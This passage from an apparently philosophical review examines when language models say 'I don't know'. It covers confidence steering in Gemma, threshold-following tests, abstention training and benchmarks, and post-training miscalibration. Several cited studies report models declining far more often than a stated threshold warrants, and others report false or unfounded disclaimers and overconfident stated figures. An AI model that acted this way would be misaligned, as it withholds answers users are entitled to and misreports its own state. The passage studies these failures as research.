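Confidence might predict declining without causing it, so Kumaran and colleagues changed confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B. From the questions Gemma had answered correctly, they took 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to option 5 and 25 on which this preference was weak. They averaged the model's activations over each set, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding activity along this direction should raise the model's confidence, and subtracting it should lower it.

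Gemma declined to answer 28% of 500 other questions without any intervention, 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers attribute about two thirds of the effect to probability moving between option 5 and the real answers, and about a quarter to a change in how readily Gemma declined at a given level of confidence.

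This is good evidence that something like confidence controls whether Gemma declines, but the test doesn't separate confidence from a tendency to choose option 5. The researchers picked the two groups of questions by how strongly Gemma preferred its answer over option 5, so the direction they found includes both. Pushing along that direction could change how often Gemma declined even if its confidence played no part.

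Pushing Gemma from answering 33.5% of the questions to answering 93% lowered its accuracy on the ones it answered only from 59.2% to 53.7%. For every 100 questions, it gave roughly 60 more answers, and its right answers rose from about 20 to about 50. Guessing at random among the four options on those 60 would have added about 15 right answers.

Raising a model's confidence in this way does not give it better evidence. Suppose the experimenter raises the confidence of the model in the running example from 0.6 to 0.97, and it then answers "Sugeno" in front of the engraver. The name still comes from the same source, and the model's answers of this kind are still wrong about 40% of the time. If the model's epistemic position was too weak for knowledge before the intervention, it still is. The intervention can therefore stop the model from saying "I don't know" without making that sentence false.

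### What stated confidence adds

Kumaran and colleagues also measured stated confidence. They showed each model its own first-phase answer and asked it to pick one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These labels were worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models, each measure helped to predict declining even after the researchers had accounted for the other.

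A model with a token confidence of 0.8 might therefore decline because, when it evaluates its answer, it rates the answer as unlikely to be right. This makes it harder to infer a standard from the model's behaviour, since the model isn't comparing one number with one threshold. The researchers found information about both measures in Gemma's activations just before the answer. After they controlled for both measures, no other information about correctness in those activations helped to predict declining, so Gemma was evidently not using a better, hidden indication of whether it was right.

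### From a 10% threshold to a 90% threshold

In the last phase, the researchers told the model to choose an answer, silently rate the chance that it was right from 0 to 100, and give the answer only if the rating was above a stated threshold, *T*%. Otherwise it should reply "5", which now meant a request for advice from an all-knowing model. They varied *T* from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

GPT-4o did decline more often as the threshold rose, and the threshold mattered about as much as its confidence. But it didn't follow the rule closely. The researchers' equation puts the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline at about

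1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with everything in percentage points. For an obedient model, that threshold would simply equal its confidence. At 80% confidence the equation gives about 46%, and at 60% it gives only about 10%. Combining it with the researchers' estimate of how gradually GPT-4o switched from answering to declining gives these chances of declining:

| Stated threshold | An obedient model at 60% or 80% | GPT-4o at 60% confidence | GPT-4o at 80% confidence |
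|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | answers | 50% | 24% |
| 50% | answers | 78% | 53% |
| 90% | declines | 93% | 80% |

So GPT-4o declines as if it followed a movable standard, but one much stricter than the prompt's. At 60% confidence and a threshold of 50%, it should answer, but it would decline about four times out of five. If the user's threshold also determined what "know" meant, and GPT-4o had said "I don't know" instead of "5", many of those claims of ignorance would be false.

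The response to thresholds also varied between models. DeepSeek's standard moved almost one for one with its confidence, Qwen's moved more, and Gemma's less. Gemma hardly responded to the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, declining less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of it and used the one under which Gemma always declined at a threshold of 100%. Gemma can therefore respond to a threshold when the wording is favourable, but it may not do so when a user types an ordinary instruction.

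### Four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues put their own proposal for stated thresholds to the test in February 2026, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They again used the open SimpleQA questions. They first asked them with no scoring rule and scored the same replies in two ways, with no penalty for errors and with a penalty of one point. The difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers, so we can work out how often each model declined:

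| Model, with no scoring rule stated | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | about 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | about 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | about 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | about 33% |

They then stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 by telling the models how much credit they would receive for declining. With one exception, the models declined more at each higher threshold. But at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below zero on the penalty scale, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that the share of right answers among those given was below the threshold, which at 0.9 means that the models were right less than 90% of the time when they were supposed to answer only if they were more than 90% likely to be right.

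The four frontier models answered too often, and their scores do not show why. They may have followed the threshold but overestimated their chances of being right, or they may have given the threshold too little weight. GPT-4o made the opposite error and declined too often.

A user is more likely to write "if you know" than to state a numerical standard. OpenAI reports that its researchers asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond with the date if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Only an extraordinarily low standard for "know" would justify giving those answers, though a single question is weak evidence.

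### Wording against threshold

The threshold hardly affects how often small open models decline to answer. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested four models with three to eight billion parameters, each at three stages of its training, on short factual questions. Moon stated the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' words, and in some prompts added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised the average rate of declining from 20% to 91%. But with the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should never make a model decline less.

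| Share of questions declined | No extra line, threshold 0.5 | No extra line, threshold 0.9 | Extra line, threshold 0.5 | Extra line, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the twelve small models | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |

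Other changes of wording also had large effects. Two paraphrases of the rule at 0.75 produced rates of 35% and 10%, and permission to abstain with no threshold produced 55%.

A model can follow the instruction and still decline at the same rate at different thresholds. If its confidence is below 0.5 on nearly every question, it should decline nearly all of them whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.9. This could be true of OLMo 3 7B, which declined 483 of 500 questions under the extra line. Only 32% of its forced answers to those questions were right, between GPT-5-mini's 9% and GPT-4o's 60%.

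Moon therefore checked whether the models had usable information about their own accuracy, using P(True) adjusted to fit their track record on the same questions. Moon then applied the threshold outside the model, releasing a forced answer only if the adjusted P(True) was high enough. On average, this released 46% of the answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, and 71% of those released at 0.5 were right. The models contained enough information to follow the threshold better than they did.

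The models may fail partly because they don't compare the probability that their answer is correct with the threshold. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the twelve small models averaged 0.037. Their average was higher, at 0.182, when the prompt contained only the numbers and no question. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 even when the prompt included its own answers. But when it had to judge the probability itself, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its rate of declining by only about three percentage points.

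### Training a model to follow a threshold

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used reinforcement learning to try to teach Qwen3-14B to follow thresholds. The model had to give a short answer or write "IDK", and the penalty for an error rose with the threshold. They trained it at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85.

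Training made the model more cautious overall. It answered 79% of the test questions before training and about 28% after practising each question at all three thresholds. But raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced answering by only about two percentage points. The reduction was just as large in a comparison model that saw the same thresholds in its prompts but always received the same penalty for an error. So the results don't show that tying the penalty to the threshold made the model more responsive to the threshold.

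One possible reason is the training method, which rewards a reply according to how much better it scores than the model's other replies to the same question. If none of the replies is "IDK", a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount. The differences between the scores stay the same, so the model learns nothing about the threshold from that question.

Terven and colleagues got better results by training a separate copy of the model to estimate whether an answer was right, and releasing the answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. This system answered about 41% of the questions at a threshold of 0.65 and 21% at 0.85, but on a second set of questions it scored slightly worse than it would have by declining every question.

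Moon's attempt to train OLMo 3 7B had a similar outcome. The model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, which was not used in training, but 31% at the stricter threshold of 0.5, which was. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. Moon also describes a study by Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) that trained models with penalties for errors. According to Moon, the study found that a single model responded only weakly to a penalty in its prompt, while separate models trained for one penalty each did well at high penalties. A model can evidently learn a cautious or a bold policy, but learning to switch between them on request seems to be harder.

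### Why the results differ

GPT-4o and the four frontier models decline more often as the threshold rises, but for most of the small models the rate barely rises. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule, so the wording can't explain all of this difference. Moon also tried that wording on a set of SimpleQA questions, and none of the four small models declined detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. The difference must therefore lie largely in the models. It may be due to size, but also to the frontier models' different training or their ability to reason at length before they answer. The largest models Moon tested have 32 billion parameters, and their rate of declining barely rose either.

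The format of the task also affects how well models decide whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues told their models to choose an answer, rate it, and then compare the rating with the threshold. Moon reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models made better decisions when the task was split into steps like these. When given the whole task in one prompt, those models declined more as the penalty grew, but not in a way that maximised their scores. Moon also reports that the RiskEval study (2026) found that how often models declined barely changed as the stated penalty rose, even though applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved their results.

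The contrast is a little exaggerated because Kumaran and colleagues varied the threshold from 0 to 100%, while Moon's comparison runs from 50% to 90%. Over that narrower range, GPT-4o's rate of declining at 60% confidence would rise by 15 points, from 78% to 93%. Most of Moon's small models also had little room to decline more, since they were already declining over 90% of the questions. But Mistral, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B had plenty of room, and their rates rose by at most about three points.

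### Reasons for declining

Most of these experiments fixed the wording of the reply, as a digit, "I abstain" or "IDK". Only "IDK" refers to knowledge, and only because the researchers chose that wording. In the prompts where Moon left the wording free, another language model classed about 20% of the replies as abstentions. More than a third of those had no phrase in the first sentence declaring an abstention. For three of the four small models, nearly all the abstentions were of this kind. A model that discusses an award without naming the winner declines to answer, but it makes no claim about knowledge that could be false.

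When a model gives a reason for declining, the reason may be false, as it was when Ling and colleagues' models called answerable items unanswerable. It may also have little to do with why the model declined. If the model declined the Rosenblatt question because of low confidence but explains that the records are incomplete, the explanation may be false even though "I don't know" is true. The rate at which a model declines therefore doesn't measure how often its disclaimers are false, no matter how many right answers an experimenter later recovers.

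### What declining shows about "know"

GPT-4o's sensitivity to thresholds fits contextualism and its rival theories equally well, because an invariantist can say that the prompt changed only how sure the model had to be before answering.

The small models' insensitivity doesn't count against contextualism either. Suppose a man calls everyone over five feet "tall", whether he is talking about schoolchildren or basketball players. He often misapplies the word, but his habit doesn't show that "tall" has the same cut-off in both conversations. Likewise, if the conversation sets the standard for "know", a model that doesn't adjust to it will say "I don't know" when the sentence is false, and will sometimes fail to say it when it would be true.

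Moon's figures can be used to estimate roughly how often such disclaimers might be false. The estimate assumes that the twelve small models had written "I don't know" instead of "I abstain", that the stated threshold was also θ, and that a right answer with confidence above θ was enough for knowledge. At a threshold of 0.5, adjusted P(True) was high enough for 46 answers in every 100 questions, and about 33 of those were right. The models gave only about 6 right answers, so at least 27 of their disclaimers would be false. At a threshold of 0.9, only 4 answers in 100 had enough confidence, so at most 4 disclaimers would be false, although the models' replies had hardly changed. An invariantist who fixes θ at 0.5 would count roughly 27 or more false disclaimers at both thresholds, and one who fixes it at 0.9 would count no more than 4 at either.

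## What calibration can and cannot say about when a disclaimer is false

Researchers who train models to say "I don't know" need a standard for "know" so they can sort questions into those the model can answer from knowledge and those it can't. Two early projects both used Meta's Llama 2 chat models and the same trivia questions, but with nearly opposite standards. The choice of standard still matters, even though those models are long out of date.

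### Ten right answers out of ten, or one

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly all ten times it was asked. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) also drew ten answers, but most of its methods required only one to be right. Both groups then trained the model to answer the known questions and to disclaim knowledge of the others.

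Suppose a model names Sugeno in six of ten attempts at the Rosenblatt question. Cheng and colleagues would train it to say that it doesn't know, which the engraver might prefer, while Yang and colleagues would train it to answer, which the quiz player might prefer. Neither group presents its rule as a theory of knowledge. Cheng and colleagues say they chose their threshold for simplicity, and Yang and colleagues call their approach "far from perfect".

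We can translate the two rules into levels of confidence. If each answer has a probability *p* of being right, all ten are right with probability *p*¹⁰, and at least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

| Chance that each answer is right | Chance that all ten are right | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | almost 0 | 40% |
| 0.2 | almost 0 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 99.99% |
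| 0.95 | 60% | almost 100% |

A question has an even chance of counting as known under the strict rule when the model's chance of answering it correctly on each try is about 0.93, and under the loose rule when that chance is about 0.07. The loose rule is hard to defend as an account of knowledge, because a model that names Tanaka nine times and Sugeno once would count as knowing that Sugeno won. *BeHonest* (2024) uses a rule in between. When the model gets a question wrong or declines to answer, the researchers draw twenty more answers and count the question as potentially known if more than a quarter are right.

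The rule for deciding what a model knows determines how many of its disclaimers count as false. After one kind of training, Cheng and colleagues' model disclaimed knowledge on about 65% of the test questions. Under their strict rule, the original model knew the answers to about 29% of those questions. A looser rule would have counted more of the same disclaimers as false.

Cheng and colleagues also report that a higher threshold produces a more truthful assistant, but their scoring partly guarantees this. They give credit for right answers and for declining unknown questions, and a higher threshold counts more questions as unknown. On a second set of questions, 75.35% were unknown by the strict rule, so a model that declined every question would have got that score, which is higher than the 72.30% their best trained model scored.

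One of Yang and colleagues' methods has no threshold. If six of the ten answers are right, the training data contain the question six times with a right answer and four times with a disclaimer. The model therefore learns to give both replies, although its confidence is the same each time. If 0.6 is enough for knowledge in that conversation, the four disclaimers are false. Otherwise they are true, and the other six examples teach the model to state something it doesn't know.

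### Credit for declining

A recent benchmark avoids sampling by choosing questions that models are unlikely to be able to answer. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, calculate an Epistemic Honesty Quotient from 3,000 questions, divided equally between four kinds:

- questions about invented people, places and works
- questions about events after the model's training data ends
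- questions about obscure but true facts
- questions about a document from which the researchers have removed the answer

If a question is about an invented person, there is no answer to know, so "I don't know" is true on any theory. Şenol and colleagues chose the obscure facts because they expected models to have little access to them, but they didn't establish that any model lacked them. The fourteen models in the main analysis answered the questions about these facts correctly and without hedging 23.6% of the time. A model that declines one of these questions may be ignorant of the answer or may be withholding it, and it gets the same credit either way.

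To check whether the models were simply declining every question about the documents, the researchers put the missing information back. The models then answered correctly 99.2% of the time. The researchers ran no comparable check for the obscure facts.

The quotient also gives more credit for declining than for being right. It gives 30% of the score for declining or hedging, 45% for avoiding flat falsehoods, and 25% for calibration. Leaving calibration aside, a disclaimer scores 0.75, a flat correct answer 0.45 and a flat wrong answer 0, so declining scores higher even when a model is certain to answer correctly. That is reasonable for questions about invented people, but less so for questions that models often get right. In its favour, the quotient gives "I'm about 60% sure it was Sugeno" as much credit as "I don't know", so it doesn't reward a model for choosing the disclaimer over the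 more informative reply.

The same study suggests that a user can't find out what a disclaimer hides by asking how confident the model is. The models had instructions to report a confidence of 0 if they gave no answer. They did so on between 6.9% and 79.6% of the questions they declined, depending on the model. When they disobeyed, eleven of the fourteen models mostly reported 1, the maximum. Two Claude models mostly gave figures such as 0.95, which may have expressed confidence in the decision to decline. None of these numbers is the probability that an unstated name is right.

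### When the right option is missing

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) use pairs of multiple-choice questions to test when models decline to answer. Their benchmark, ArcticAbstain, has 194 questions based on findings from Arctic research. In one version of each question, the model can choose the right answer, one of three wrong answers or "I abstain from answering". In the other, a fourth wrong answer replaces the right one. Abstaining when the right answer is available counts as "false abstention", and choosing an answer when all of them are wrong counts as "false commitment".

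Eight recent models abstained on between 0.0% and 63.0% of the questions when the right answer was among the options. Removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by only 5.05 percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra had the highest rate and the largest increase, from 63.0% to 74.1%. If success means choosing the right answer when it is available and abstaining when it isn't, a model that always abstained would succeed half the time. Astra succeeded 54% of the time, and the other seven models succeeded less than 50% of the time. No Arctic scientist checked the questions, so some of the answers marked right may be wrong.

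Wilcox and colleagues classify a reply by the options on offer, but the truth of a disclaimer depends on the model's own epistemic position. A "false abstention" therefore needn't involve a false claim of ignorance. If a model has no idea which of the four answers is right, "I don't know" is true even though the right one is among them. Conversely, a model that remembers the original finding would be right to reject four wrong options, but "I don't know" would be false as its reply to the question itself.

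### Counting false disclaimers

To count false disclaimers, we need to know the model's favoured answer to each question it disclaims and how confident it is in that answer. Researchers seldom have this information. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) observes that we can't tell how many refused questions a model could have answered correctly. But suppose an experimenter has a favoured answer and a confidence level for each of 100 disclaimers, and the model is perfectly calibrated, so its confidence matches how often it is right at each level. The distribution of confidence levels in this example is invented.

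| Confidence in the hidden favourite | Disclaimers | Expected number with the right favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 30 × 0.2 = 6 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 30 × 0.4 = 12 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 20 × 0.6 = 12 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 15 × 0.8 = 12 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 |

In about 47 of the 100 disclaimers, the answer the model withheld is right. The other 53 disclaimers are true under any standard, because a wrong answer can't be knowledge. A disclaimer that withholds a right answer can be false only if the model's confidence is at least θ, so for each value of θ we drop the rows below it and add up the right answers in the remaining rows.

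| θ | Rows that count | Expected number hiding a right answer at or above θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 | 12 + 12 + 4.75 = 28.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 and 0.95 | 12 + 4.75 = 16.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 4.75 |
| 0.99 | none | 0 |

These are averages, so the actual number will vary. If errors on different questions are independent, the number at θ = 0.5 will fall between about 26 and 31 roughly two thirds of the time.

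If knowledge requires more than a right answer and enough confidence, the figures are upper limits on the number of false disclaimers. Suppose that half of the right answers at 0.6 come from loose associations, like the one between Sugeno and fuzzy systems, which are too unreliable to give knowledge. Then six of the twelve disclaimers counted as false in that row are true, and the total at θ = 0.5 falls to 22.75. Lottery-like cases would lower it further, since a high probability is not enough for knowledge there. The number of false disclaimers could exceed the limit only if people can know things in which they have little confidence, as Radford believed Jean could.

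The total also can't show whether contextualists are right. Suppose the model gives half of the disclaimers in each row to quiz players, for whom θ is 0.5, and half to engravers, for whom it is 0.95. A contextualist would expect at most 28.75/2 + 4.75/2 = 16.75 of them to be false. An invariantist who fixes θ at 0.75 for everyone gets the same total. They disagree only about individual disclaimers. For example, if a quiz player's disclaimer hides a right answer at 0.6, the contextualist may call it false, but the invariantist calls it true.

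More calibration data would not settle this disagreement. Even if we knew exactly how often the model is right at every level of confidence, we would still need a theory of what "know" means, or evidence about how people use the word, to decide whether 0.6 is enough to count as knowing at a quiz.

### What a group of answers tells us about one

Calibration is also weak evidence about any single disclaimer. Suppose the twenty disclaimers at 0.6 withhold ten answers about engineering prizes, nine of them right, and ten about old football scores, three of them right. Twelve of the twenty answers are right, so the model is perfectly calibrated at 0.6, yet its answers about prizes are right 90% of the time.

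If an engraver then asks about the Rosenblatt Award, we could use either figure to describe the model's position. If θ measures the model's own confidence, the relevant figure is 0.6. If it measures reliability, 0.9 seems better, but then we might also separate Japanese prizewinners from others, or recent prizes from old ones. Calibration gives us no reason to prefer any of these groupings. With θ at 0.75, using the figure for prizes would add as many as nine false disclaimers to the 16.75 in the table.

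Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define calibration relative to a set of questions, so a model may be calibrated on one set and not on another. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared two versions of Llama 2 and found that paraphrasing a question affected the answers of the chat version more than those of the version without chat training. A confidence of 0.6 may therefore depend partly on how the user worded the question.

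### How post-training changes calibration

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a base model. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on example conversations and rewarding good replies. This second stage, post-training, often makes the model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues asked a model the same question repeatedly and took the share of the most common answer as its confidence. They counted "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as one answer. For base models that replied with a word or a sentence, this share matched the chance of the answer being right quite well. The two matched less reliably after post-training, or when the model reasoned at length before answering. These results bear on the objection that sampling measures how often a model gives an answer,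 not how likely the answer is to be right.

Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation with how base models learn. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 70% of the time on certain questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could predict its training text better by lowering the favourite's probability whenever it is 70%. Training should remove such an easily corrected error, provided the model can tell before it starts writing how likely it is to give each answer. It usually can't if it must first work through a long chain of reasoning. Post-training with rewards doesn't aim to predict text, so it no longer pushes the model to correct the error. They prove part of this argument mathematically and leave part as a conjecture.

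In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar change in token probability. They asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained | Right when confidence is 0.95 or more, base | Right when confidence is 0.95 or more, post-trained |
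|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 97% | 74% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 96% | 77% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that post-training increased the number of wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.95 by a factor of 10 to 35. The number of right answers at that level also rose, so the percentages changed less. The factor of 35 is doubtful because the paper gives inconsistent figures for Qwen3-8B, the model it comes from. It reports a rise from 50 to 1,768 such errors in one place but from 92 to 924, a factor of about 10, in another.

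Their figures don't support well their claim that most of the increase comes from changes in the models' parameters. When they gave the post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models, Qwen3-8B made 378 confident errors, compared with 924 in its usual chat format and 92 for the base model. So only about a third of the increase remained without the chat format. The share was about 15% for LLaMA-3-8B and about half for Mistral-7B.

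When a post-trained model gives 0.95 confidence to an answer about an engraver, the chance that the answer is right may therefore be closer to 0.75. The five disclaimers at 0.95 in the count would then hide between three and four right answers instead of 4.75. Repeated sampling does not reliably catch these errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to questions that post-trained models had confidently got wrong, the same wrong answer kept coming back in 68.4% of cases.

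The effect of post-training on calibration depends on the method. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further training on example answers restored good calibration to a small Qwen model that reward-based training had made overconfident. The examples covered the same seven kinds of task as the tests, so it is unclear whether the improvement would extend to a question about an engineering prize.

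### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

If post-training distorts token probabilities, the model's stated confidence might be a better guide. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research from 2023 which found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in post-trained models.

Confidence can be comparatively well calibrated and still be badly calibrated. Şenol and colleagues measured the calibration error of stated confidence on questions that the models answered without hedging. It ranged from 0.14 for Claude 5 Sonnet to 0.74 for Gemma 4 31B and was above 0.5 for half of the fourteen models. The researchers had chosen questions meant to be unanswerable for the models, and any unhedged answer to two of the four kinds was bound to be wrong. The errors would probably be smaller on ordinary trivia, but these questions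 ought to elicit disclaimers, so overconfidence on them is particularly relevant here.

The stated number also depends on who seems to have given the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes research by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which post-trained models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied it. A user who asks "How likely is it that Sugeno won?" may therefore get a lower number than one who first gets the model to guess "Sugeno" and then asks how sure it is. If we measured the model's confidence by its stated number, the disclaimer could be true by the first user's method and false by the second's, even with the same θ.

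### Whose confidence a rescaled probability is

Experimenters can correct poor calibration from outside the model, as Kumaran and colleagues did when they rescaled GPT-4o's token probabilities. Suppose this rescaling turns a raw 0.99 for Sugeno into 0.6. The uncorrected model is like a thermometer that reads three degrees too high. Someone with a correction table can work out the true temperature, but the thermometer still shows the wrong one.

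The raw figure of 0.99 is more relevant to whether the model believes that Sugeno won, because it reflects how strongly the model favours his name. But knowledge also requires a good enough epistemic position, and the corrected figure of 0.6 is more relevant to that because it reflects how often such answers are right. Lewis's Rule of Belief also supports using the corrected figure, since a model whose answers are wrong 40% of the time arguably ought to take Tanaka seriously, even if it gives him almost no probability. If so, the engraver's disclaimer is true despite the raw 0.99.

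The opposite case is harder. Suppose the raw probability is 0.6 but 97% of the model's answers at that level are right. Someone who thinks knowledge depends on reliability could say the model knows who won and its disclaimer is false even for the engraver. Someone who thinks a knower must have good reasons could object that only the experimenter has any reason to trust the answer that much, because the track record is in her notes and not in the model. If she put the record in the prompt, the model would have that reason too.
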